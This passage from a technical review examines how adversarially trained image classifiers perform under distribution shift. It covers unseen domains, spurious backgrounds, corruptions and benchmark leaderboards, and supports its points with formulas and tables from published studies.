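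That doesn't make the transformed line right. The doubtful labels in CINIC-10 alone would keep a real model below 100%, and nobody has built one that gets anywhere near 90% on the original images. The ceiling is best read as an estimate of how little current methods would achieve if they kept improving at the same rate. Methods above the line could exceed it, and Li and colleagues look for training methods of that kind.

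The trend can also fail when the attack changes. On the original images, robust accuracy at 8/255 explains 98% of the variation in robust accuracy at 12/255, 83% of the variation under an attack that shifts colours, and 74% under L2 attacks of radius 0.5. It explains only 10% under an attack that bends the image slightly, and 2% under one version of an attack limited by LPIPS, a perceptual distance. Predictions for shifted images therefore apply only to the attack used to fit the line.

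### Unseen domains

Fitting each of these lines required labelled images from one shift or a fixed mixture of shifts, so the line can predict how a new model will do on that shift or mixture, but not how models will do on other shifts. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) shows experimentally how wrong predictions for a new shift can be.

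They trained ResNet-50s on images from several sources, or domains, and tested them on a domain left out of training. In the PACS dataset, a network might train on photographs, art and cartoons and then classify sketches. The networks started from ImageNet weights and trained on a mixture of unaltered images and images attacked within an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The table gives accuracies on the training domains and on the unseen domain, averaged over four runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

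| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Share of robust accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 → 75.3 | 76.0 → 56.7 | 75 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0 → 52.2 | 52.3 → 34.0 | 65 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 79.7 → 69.2 | 58.8 → 47.1 | 80 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6 → 27.5 | 52.9 → 4.0 | 7 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from hospitals) | 95.3 → 91.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 73 |

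Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalizes to unseen domains. In four of the five datasets, networks keep most of their robustness, in shares similar to those on CIFAR-10. In the fifth, TerraIncognita, they keep almost none on wildlife pictures from unfamiliar camera locations. The OfficeHome and TerraIncognita networks have nearly the same robust accuracy in familiar domains (52.3% and 52.9%), but differ by 30 points in unseen ones.

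On all five datasets, training with TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than the mixed training in the familiar domains, and this ranking held in the unseen domain. On PACS and TerraIncognita, however, the difference in the unseen domain was about as large as the variation between runs. On unattacked images from the unseen domains, TRADES was less accurate than the mixed training on four datasets and slightly more accurate on VLCS. A standard network was the most accurate on these images in all five, which agrees with the ImageNet results on new photographs.

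Clean accuracy can hide a loss of robustness. In the hospital data, clean accuracy was only four points lower at the unseen hospital, but robust accuracy was 22 points lower. This result needs some caution, because Miller and colleagues found results on the same dataset unusually erratic. Among their standard models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested only one unseen hospital, and robust accuracy across their four runs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

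One might hope to predict the loss from how different the new images look. Alhamoud and colleagues tried this with randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the next most common one at most $p_B$, then no change with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

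can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is a proof for the given image, whereas surviving an attack only shows that one attack failed. On PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6% in the unseen domain, but at the unseen hospital it fell by about four times as much.

They then compared similar guarantees, for rescaling and sideways shifts, with FID, a common measure of the distance between two sets of images. Photographs were farthest from the other three PACS domains on this measure, yet the guarantees carried over best to photographs. For sideways shifts, the average certified range was slightly larger on photographs than on the training domains. Four domains are too few to rule out a weak relation, but the result shows that a large visual difference doesn't always come with a large loss of certified robustness.

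### Prediction without labels

Someone who uses a classifier in a new setting often has many images from it but no labels. Several methods estimate the classifier's accuracy from the unlabeled images alone, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for such methods.

Garg and colleagues (2022) use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on a new source. On labelled images from the original source, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimate. If the model is 90% accurate on the original images and 75% of the new ones exceed the threshold, the estimate is 75%. The method fails when the shift lowers the model's accuracy without lowering its confidence.

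Baek and colleagues (2022) instead measure how often pairs from a set of many models agree, which requires no labels. Where clean accuracies follow a line on the transformed scale, agreement rates tend to follow nearly the same line. Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreement on unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy.

Both methods estimate clean accuracy, and robust accuracy is harder because it combines correctness with stability. Stability on its own needs no labels, since one can attack an image and see whether the model's answer changes. Let $C$ be clean accuracy and $S$ the share of images on which no permitted change alters the answer. Robust accuracy $R$ is the share that is both correct and stable, so

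$$\max(0,\;C+S-1)\;\le\;R\;\le\;\min(C,S)$$

With an estimated clean accuracy of 76% and a stability of 60%, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 60%. It would be about 46% ($0.76\times0.60$) if correctness and stability were unrelated, and higher if correct answers are more stable than wrong ones. Labelling and attacking 1,000 images gives a much narrower estimate, with a margin of error of about three points if robust accuracy is about 45%, and doesn't require assuming that the new shift resembles an old one.

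## When does adversarial training make a model worse under shift?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and accuracy on most new test sets drops by the same amount. The drop is larger under fog and low contrast, and it can also be larger when the object's surroundings change. A spurious feature is a property that helps predict the label in the training data but does not determine it. Most photographs of ships contain water, for example, so a classifier can recognize ships partly by the water. It will do well on any test set where ships are at sea and badly on ships in dry dock.

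### A linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this with a model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$$

The features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and $W$ is independent Gaussian noise. Some features are core and the rest are spurious. The true weights $\theta^*$ are zero on the spurious features, which correlate with $Y$ only through the core ones. With unlimited data, standard training finds $\theta^*$, so the model does not use the spurious features.

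Now let an attacker change $X$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm. The attacker can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and will move it in whichever direction makes the error larger:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Averaging over the Gaussian data gives the loss that adversarial training minimizes. With $\sigma_\theta^2$ for the mean squared error without an attack, it is

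$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

Training therefore has to keep $\|\theta\|_q$ small as well as the error, and the attack's norm determines what that means.

- Against an L1 attack, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the largest single weight. Moving some weight from a core feature to a spurious one lowers it.
- Against an L2 attack, it is the Euclidean length of the weights. Spreading weight lowers this too, since weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have length 0.71 while weights of 1 and 0 have length 1.
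- Against an L-infinity attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights. Spreading weight leaves the sum unchanged, so a less informative feature brings no advantage.

The last case changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. A feature with three times the spread needs only a third of the weight for the same effect on the prediction, so adversarial training penalizes its use less. A change of $\varepsilon$ is small compared with that feature's normal variation.

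### Two features with numbers

Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. $Y$ equals the core feature plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker's radius is 0.5. Minimizing the loss above gives the weights in the table. The last three columns show the mean squared error without an attack when the correlation stays at 0.8, disappears or reverses.

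| Attack in training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error at 0.8 | Error at 0 | Error at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| L1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.167 | 0.289 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.121 |
| L-infinity | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| L-infinity, spurious feature three times as large | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.074 |

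(In the last row, the spurious weight is multiplied by three to make it comparable with the others.)

Under the L2 attack, the model in the table has an adversarial loss of 0.292, compared with 0.322 for the best model that ignores the spurious feature. Using the spurious feature therefore helps against the attacker, but the error nearly triples when the correlation disappears. Doubling the L2 radius to 1 gives a core weight of 0.44 and a spurious weight of 0.25, so the spurious weight rises from under a fifth of the core weight to more than half. Under the L-infinity attack, the spurious feature gets no weight unless its scale is more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that of the core feature.

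Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core and three spurious features. They acknowledge that their theory requires the two kinds of feature to be separate parts of the input, which fits a background better than an object's colour. It also assumes unlimited data. In their model, standard training ignores spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them or leave it at zero, whereas real networks with standard training do use backgrounds.

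### Backgrounds in real images

An earlier study had already found the effect in networks. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10, about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the outline of each object marked. They added noise either to the object or to the background. If accuracy is $a_{fg}$ with noise on the object and $a_{bg}$ with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ is the mean of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

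$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

ResNets trained against L2 attacks depended relatively more on the background than standard ResNets did, which surprised the researchers.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 robust ImageNet networks, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained at five radii in each norm. Training in either norm lowered the score on RIVAL10, but only L2 training lowered it on a similar test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between ImageNet's 1,000 classes than between RIVAL10's ten, so the spurious features in ImageNet have a smaller scale.

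Two other tests change the background. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap is how much lower accuracy is with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones. Nine of the ten L2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network of the same design, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did, the number expected by chance. The ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

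The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues refitted only the last layer of each network, then compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures. The accuracy gap was larger than the standard network's for all ten networks adversarially trained with L2 perturbations and for six of the ten trained with L-infinity perturbations.

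The gaps grow with the training radius, and the largest come from networks that few people would use on ordinary images. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% loss classifies 56.1% of the original ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 75.8% for a ResNet-50 with standard training. One trained adversarially at a radius of 0.25 gets 74.1%.

ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, provides weaker evidence that adversarial training makes a model worse under shift. Robust networks keep a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than standard networks do, while the share they keep under synthetic noise, blur and digital corruptions is roughly constant. But less accurate standard networks also keep a smaller share on ObjectNet. In Liu and colleagues' tables, a standard VGG19 keeps 19% of its accuracy and a standard ConvNext-S keeps 30%. When robust and standard networks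 had equal clean accuracy, neither kind did consistently better on ObjectNet.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, on CIFAR-10. They tinted most images red in five classes and green in the other five, then trained networks without attacks. The stronger the link between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The tint helps because an attacker limited to the usual radii cannot remove it. It adds 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual L-infinity radius, and its L2 length of about 8 is 16 times the usual L2 radius.

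Attacks can also be designed to target backgrounds. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used one perturbation for all the images from a given source instead of one per image. They argue that a shared perturbation mostly disturbs what the images have in common, such as grass, and leaves the individual objects alone. After training on ImageNet-9 pictures with same-class backgrounds, their network scored 72.6% on random backgrounds, compared with 71.9% for a standard network. The gain is small, but adversarial training with L2 attacks usually produces a loss.

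### When the trade-off breaks

The linear theory cannot explain why some L-infinity networks depended less on backgrounds than standard ones, as Moayeri and colleagues observed in a few wider ResNets. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible reason. They study classification into two classes, where standard training does use the spurious feature. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees with probability $\zeta$. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, and its separability is

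$$m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $\pm\mu$ are the cluster centres and $\Sigma$ is the spread within each cluster. For a core feature used alone, a separability of 1 allows 84% accuracy and a separability of 4 allows 98%.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update. The paper therefore fits one classifier to clean data, attacks the data once using that classifier, and fits a second classifier to the result. It then tests the second classifier on clean data in which the spurious feature is useless ($\zeta=0.5$).

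Training with L2 attacks lowered accuracy on this test or brought no consistent gain. Training with L-infinity attacks raised accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, over a wide range of separabilities. It also raised accuracy when the correlation was very strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, training with either type of attack could lower accuracy.

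The formula for the second classifier suggests why. If each feature is a single number with variance 1, the weights are proportional to

$$\big(\mu_1-\varepsilon\delta_1,\;\;c\,\mu_2-\varepsilon\delta_2\big)$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ give the direction of the attack and $c$ grows with the spurious correlation. An L-infinity attack subtracts the same amount from both weights, so the smaller weight loses the larger share. With $c$ held fixed, weights of 2 and 0.2 become 1.9 and 0.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which halves the relative weight of the spurious feature. An L2 attack is proportional to the weights and shrinks both by about 5%, so their ratio stays the same. But $c$ also tends to rise a little under attack, because a correlated cue is worth more when the classes are harder to tell apart, and under L2 attacks nothing offsets this.

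A moderate correlation keeps the weight on the spurious feature small. If the correlation is nearly perfect, $c$ is close to 1 and the more separable feature has the larger weight.

Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern on synthetic data with two features, using both their two-step procedure and ordinary adversarial training. They did not test real images, where nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background is. Their analysis shows that the trade-off is not inevitable, but we can't yet use it to predict whether a given image classifier will have this trade-off.

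### Biomedical images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes nonrobust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. For example, an attacker can easily remove a faint texture, but the texture may be just as predictive in new pictures from the same source. Spurious features are different, because a feature such as a blue background may mislead the model on new pictures even though it is hard for an attacker to remove. Adversarial training reduces reliance on the faint texture and may increase reliance on the background.

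Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, measured what nonrobust features contribute on five MedMNIST datasets, which include tissue slides, X-rays, CT and ultrasound. They trained three WideResNets per dataset at 32 by 32 pixels: a standard one, a robust one (TRADES, L-infinity radius 4/255) and one that could learn only nonrobust features. For the third, they altered each training image until the standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the label. To a person, the altered images look like the originals with the wrong labels. They tested the networks on the original test sets and on MedMNIST-C, which adds noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

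| Dataset | Standard, original (%) | Robust, original (%) | Standard, corrupted (%) | Robust, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by 2 to 12 points, but on four of them it raised accuracy on the corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. On the fifth, a set of chest X-rays called PneumoniaMNIST, the adversarially trained network was not the most accurate on corrupted images.

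The networks with only nonrobust features scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. So these features are useful on images like those in training. On corrupted images, the networks did little better than guessing, except on PneumoniaMNIST.

These gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-10, partly because the standard networks do so badly. Mouton and colleagues note that training with corruption-like alterations, which they did not try, might narrow the gap, and that they tested only artificial corruptions. The results may differ for a change of hospital, since the standard network did best at the unseen hospital in the study by Alhamoud and colleagues.

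### How L2 training can help and harm

L2 training gives a small advantage on corruptions, yet it also increases reliance on backgrounds the most. The two-feature example shows how both can be true. Suppose that independent noise of variance $s^2$ disturbs each feature. The error then grows by $s^2\|\theta\|_2^2$:

$$\text{standard: }0.010+1.00\,s^2\qquad\qquad\text{L2-trained: }0.025+0.66\,s^2$$

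At $s=0.5$, the L2-trained model has an error of 0.19 and the standard model has an error of 0.26. The L2-trained model's weights are smaller and spread over two cues, so noise in either cue affects it less. But if the correlation reverses and there is no noise, its error is 0.121, while the standard model's is still 0.010.

Most corruptions, like the noise in this example, leave the object in its usual setting. A blurred ship is still on water, so a network that also uses the water as a cue can still rely on it. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore no evidence that a network will recognize ships on land.

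### Could CIFAR-10.1 or CINIC-10 reveal the harm?

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new images have features that the training images lack, such as a new drawing style. In a correlation shift, the same features occur but go with different labels. The harm from spurious features should show up mainly under correlation shift, which they define as

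$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

Here $z$ ranges over the non-causal features that occur in both sets, and $p$ and $q$ are their distributions in the old and new data. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For ImageNetV2, the resampled ImageNet test set, they estimate a correlation shift of 0.49 and a diversity shift of only 0.01. So even repeating a collection procedure might change correlations. But the estimate is fragile because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class. The loss of clean accuracy on the original test set also already explains how much worse adversarially trained networks do on ImageNetV2, so if the correlations did change, the change does not seem to hurt robust networks in particular.

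Ye and colleagues don't estimate the correlation shift in CIFAR-10.1, but a large one is unlikely because the search words were matched to those of CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues also had the person choosing new images for a word first look through the CIFAR-10 images for that word, so the backgrounds probably stayed similar, with stealth bombers still shown in the sky. The set is also too small to show a modest effect. If 5% of its images had misleading backgrounds and a robust model lost an extra 20 points on those, its total score would fall by one point, which is less than the margin of error.

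CIFAR-10 contains cues that such matching could preserve. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in each test image, choosing them separately for each network. The networks classified these remnants about as accurately as the full images, although people could not recognize the objects. An adversarially robust network also relied on such remnants. Accuracy on a closely matched test set cannot show whether a model uses the object or these cues.

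CINIC-10 offers a better chance because its ImageNet part is large enough to detect a difference of half a point, and its looser framing may leave more background in view. But Darlow and colleagues chose the images by class, without separating objects from their usual surroundings, so most ships are presumably still on water. If a robust model did lose more accuracy than expected, the cause could equally be the framing, the doubtful labels or the shrinking of larger photographs.

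RIVAL10 would allow a more direct test, since it has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10 and marks where each object is. One could shrink its images to 32 by 32 pixels, paste the objects onto backgrounds from the same class or another class, and compare CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without adversarial examples. Ships and birds would be good first classes, because in the RIVAL10 study, noise in the background often harmed their recognition more than noise on the object did.

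## Can one model resist both attacks and corruptions?

Adversarial training usually makes a CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise and blur, but training for corruptions gives almost no resistance to attack at the usual radii. Li and colleagues attacked two of the best models in the CIFAR-10-C ranking. CARD-Deck, the ensemble of compressed networks, is 96.5% accurate on the original images but only 1.0% accurate under L-infinity attacks of radius 8/255. For the best model of Kireev and colleagues, the corresponding accuracies are 94.7% and 0.1%. On unattacked shifted images, the two models are 83.5% and 80.3% accurate, higher than any adversarially trained model in the benchmark's tables.

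Kireev and colleagues trained their model against a kind of attack, but within a small radius chosen for accuracy on corruptions. In plain L2 adversarial training, the best radius for corruptions was 0.1. The usual L2 test allows changes five times as large, and an L-infinity attack of 8/255 can make changes 17 times as large in L2 norm. Resistance to attack hardly extends beyond the radius used in training, although tolerance of random noise does.

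The linear network from Ford and colleagues' argument shows how a model can resist noise but not attacks. If the decision boundary is 0.3 away from an image, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes an error on about one noisy copy in 740, but an L2 attack of radius 0.5 always succeeds. Moving the boundary just beyond 0.5 would defeat the attack but lower the error rate in noise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cares only about noise therefore has little reason to give up clean accuracy for the extra distance.

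Small-radius training does protect against weaker attacks. Kireev and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks at L2 radii from 0.05 to 0.5 and found them much more robust than a standard network.

### Attacks limited by perceived difference

Their best model comes from a variant of adversarial training that replaces the L2 norm with LPIPS, the distance based on a trained network's activations. With $\phi_l(x)$ for the values in layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ for that layer's weight, the distance is

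$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_l\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

In perceptual adversarial training, the attack searches for the image with the highest loss within a given LPIPS distance of the original. This takes far more computation than an L2 attack. If an L2 attack exceeds its distance limit, shrinking the change brings the image back within it, but there is no such formula for LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, approximated the solution with attacks of about ten steps. Their Fast PAT version took 9.4 hours to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 hours for single-step L2 training.

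Kireev and colleagues avoid the search for an image. Suppose LPIPS used only one inner layer, and let $h$ be the part of the network after it. Any change to the image changes that layer's values by some amount $u$, and the LPIPS limit is simply a limit on the length of $u$. The attacker's problem then becomes

$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),\,y\big)$$

provided that some image actually produces the change $u$. Kireev and colleagues drop this last condition. What remains is an ordinary L2 attack on the layer's values, which a single gradient step can approximate.

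The full method does this in six places: the image, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the four main stages of the network. For each training image, it computes the gradient of the loss at all six places, moves each set of values along its gradient by the full permitted length, and updates the weights with all these changes in place. The permitted length is larger for layers with more values and smaller for deeper layers. Training takes 1.8 hours.

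Dropping the condition gives the attacker more options, so the exact solution would give a loss at least as high as that of the true perceptual attack. Using a single step and hand-set limits removes that guarantee. Even so, the resulting network withstood a separate multi-step LPIPS attack better than networks trained with L2 attacks or Fast PAT.

On CIFAR-10-C, the relaxed method scores 84.1%, compared with 83.4% for L2 training. Three repeated runs averaged 84.0%. The gain over L2 training comes entirely from frosted glass and the three kinds of noise, where accuracy rises by 2.4 to 4.5 points. On the other eleven corruptions, accuracy falls very slightly on average, including drops of almost a point each on fog and contrast. L2 training at twice the radius achieves similar accuracy on Gaussian noise and frosted glass, but it is five points worse on fog. The relaxed method therefore improves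 the trade-off between noise and fog but doesn't remove it.

Perceptual training can also produce resistance to L-infinity attacks if the radius is large. Li and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, using larger perceptual radii than those that work best on corruptions. The models were 28.6% and 30.4% accurate under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, but only 71.6% and 82.4% accurate on clean images.

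### Combining adversarial training with AugMix

AugMix alters copies of each training image with short random chains of simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels, and then blends the copies. An optional consistency loss penalizes differences between the class probabilities the model predicts for the original and for two such blends.

Kireev and colleagues added their relaxed method to AugMix and to DeepAugment, which also alters training images. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images.

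| Other training method | CIFAR-10-C, without → with relaxed method (%) | Corrupted ImageNet-100, without → with relaxed method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 → 84.1 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 → 87.8 | not reported |
| AugMix | 86.6 → 88.5 | 52.3 → 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6 → 89.6 | 59.3 → 61.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the gain shrinks as the other method gets better, which suggests that the methods correct many of the same errors. With the consistency loss, ordinary L2 training raises accuracy from 88.6% to 89.0%, and the relaxed method adds another 0.6 points. On ImageNet-100, the relaxed method instead adds more to AugMix than to standard training. In the last row, it lowers accuracy on undamaged ImageNet-100 images from 88.4% to 87.1%.

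The model that scored 89.6% scored 0.1% under attack. These combinations show that small-radius adversarial training is useful alongside augmentation, but they don't show that the resulting models are secure against attacks.

Augmentation can also help at the usual radius. Croce and colleagues maintain a model list that includes two WideResNet-34-10 models that Addepalli and colleagues trained without extra images. One comes from a paper on augmentation for adversarial training, and the other comes from a paper on training with larger attacks.

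| Paper | Original test set (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger attacks | 85.3 | 76.8 | 58.0 |
| Augmentation | 88.7 | 80.1 | 57.8 |

The second model is over three points more accurate on corrupted images and has almost the same resistance to attack. Its lead on the original images is equally large, so the recipe seems to have improved general accuracy more than tolerance of corruptions in particular.

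Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy under noise dropped with AutoAugment and a scheme called IDBH, but not with the other augmentations they tested. They suspect the cause is an image operation that only these two schemes use.

### Robust accuracy above the trend

Li and colleagues also looked for methods that improve on the trend line for robust accuracy. Their measure, adversarial effective robustness, is the number of points by which a model's robust accuracy under shift exceeds the line's prediction. The table compares several kinds of training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks of L-infinity radius 8/255.

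| Training | Clean, original (%) | Clean, shifted (%) | Robust, original (%) | Robust, shifted (%) | Above trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| Variation regularization | 72.9 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 31.4 | 1.7 |
| Several attacks with REx | 78.0 | 59.9 | 43.3 | 26.2 | 0.5 |
| Self-supervised adversarial training | 82.3 | 64.2 | 49.4 | 30.1 | 0.1 |
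| Relaxed perceptual training with AugMix | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | not meaningful |

Variation regularization adds to adversarial training a penalty on the largest difference between the network's features for two attacked copies of the same image. Dai and colleagues designed it in 2022 to protect against unfamiliar attacks, so Li and colleagues were surprised that it also helped on shifted images. It raises robust accuracy under shift by only 1.2 points and lowers clean accuracy under shift by 8.2 points.

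REx trains a network to perform equally well on data from different domains by penalizing differences in loss between them. Ibrahim and colleagues combined it with training against several types of attack, treating each type as a domain. This combination gives lower clean and robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, on both original and shifted images. Li and colleagues still consider such combinations promising and suggest using groups of images as the domains instead. This seems to suit the problem better, because the penalty would then apply to differences in loss between groups of images rather than between attacks.

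More data, different architectures and larger networks bring bigger gains in robust accuracy, but mostly along the trend.

| Dataset and model | Robust, original (%) | Robust, shifted (%) | Above trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, no extra images | 57.2 | 35.9 | 0.30 |
| The same with synthetic images | 66.2 | 42.8 | 0.74 |
| The same with real images | 66.0 | 42.6 | 0.71 |
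| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.9 | 38.5 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-106-16 | 64.8 | 41.4 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 43.6 | 14.1 | −1.26 |
| ImageNet, ConvNext-B | 56.0 | 21.7 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 45.9 | 18.0 | 1.51 |

Extra images raise robust accuracy under shift by about seven points, only 0.4 points more than the line predicts. Individual CIFAR-10 models often lie a point or so from the line, so the 0.4 could easily be ordinary scatter. Synthetic images work as well as real ones.

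The evidence on model size is mixed. Li and colleagues conclude from averages over three families that larger networks do better relative to the trend. The ConvNexts improve by 1.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the WideResNets barely change. The ImageNet ResNets get worse, from −0.53 points for ResNet-50 to −1.26 for ResNet-152.

Architecture has a clearer effect. ViT-B leads ResNet-152 by only 2.3 points on the original images but by 3.9 under shift. ConvNext-B is still more robust than ViT-B on shifted images, because it starts ten points higher. So lying above the trend is not enough to recommend a model. In an extreme case, a network trained against colour changes lies 2.6 points above the trend, but its robust accuracy is only 8.5% on the original images and 3.4% under shift.

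Li and colleagues also highlight three other training methods whose accuracy under unfamiliar attacks is 9 to 16 points above the trend for those attacks. On shifted images, two of the three fall below the corresponding trend, and the third is at most a rounding error above it. Resisting new attacks and handling new images seem to require different methods.

### The leaderboards

RobustBench lists CARD-Deck and NoisyMix as tied for first on CIFAR-10-C, with 92.78%. NoisyMix combines augmentation with noise added during training, so part of its score may come from training on noise similar to the test noise. The newest entries in this ranking date from 2022.

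A WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 now leads the ranking for L-infinity attacks, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. The L2 leader in the model list of Croce and colleagues dates from 2023 and has 84.97% robust and 95.54% clean accuracy. Neither model has a published entry in the corruption ranking.

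Few models have scores on both tests. The table includes the strongest of them, along with the two corruption specialists.

| Model | Original test set (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.6 | 92.8 | 1.0 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| Kireev, with AugMix | 94.8 | 89.6 | 0.1 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| Rebuffi, L2 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 82.3 | L2, 0.5 |
| Gowal, L2, extra images | 94.7 | 87.7 | 80.5 | L2, 0.5 |
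| Rebuffi, L-infinity | 92.2 | 82.8 | 66.6 | L-infinity, 8/255 |

The L2 version of the Rebuffi recipe has the best combined result among these models. It is 4.6 points behind the top models on corruptions and withstands L2 attacks on 82.3% of the original images. So one network can do well on both tests, although this one is very large and used extra training images.

The 2023 L2 leader may be slightly better overall than the Rebuffi model. It is 2.7 points more robust, and its CIFAR-10-C score is probably similar, since its clean accuracy on Li and colleagues' mixture of corruptions and new images is 80.0%, against 79.9% for the Rebuffi model. The L-infinity leader would score about 84% on CIFAR-10-C if its accuracy fell by the nine points typical of large L-infinity models.

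The Rebuffi model's resistance is also narrower than one might expect from its score. Its accuracy averages 31.7% under six attacks it was not trained for, including L-infinity attacks of 8/255.

Small networks are much further from resisting both. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 81.9% on the original images, 73.7% on corrupted ones and 48.1% under L-infinity attack, averaged over three runs. The score on corrupted images almost exactly matches what Kireev and colleagues found at 8/255. The fully trained robust vision transformer of Wang and colleagues does a little better than the ResNet-18 on corruptions and worse under attack.

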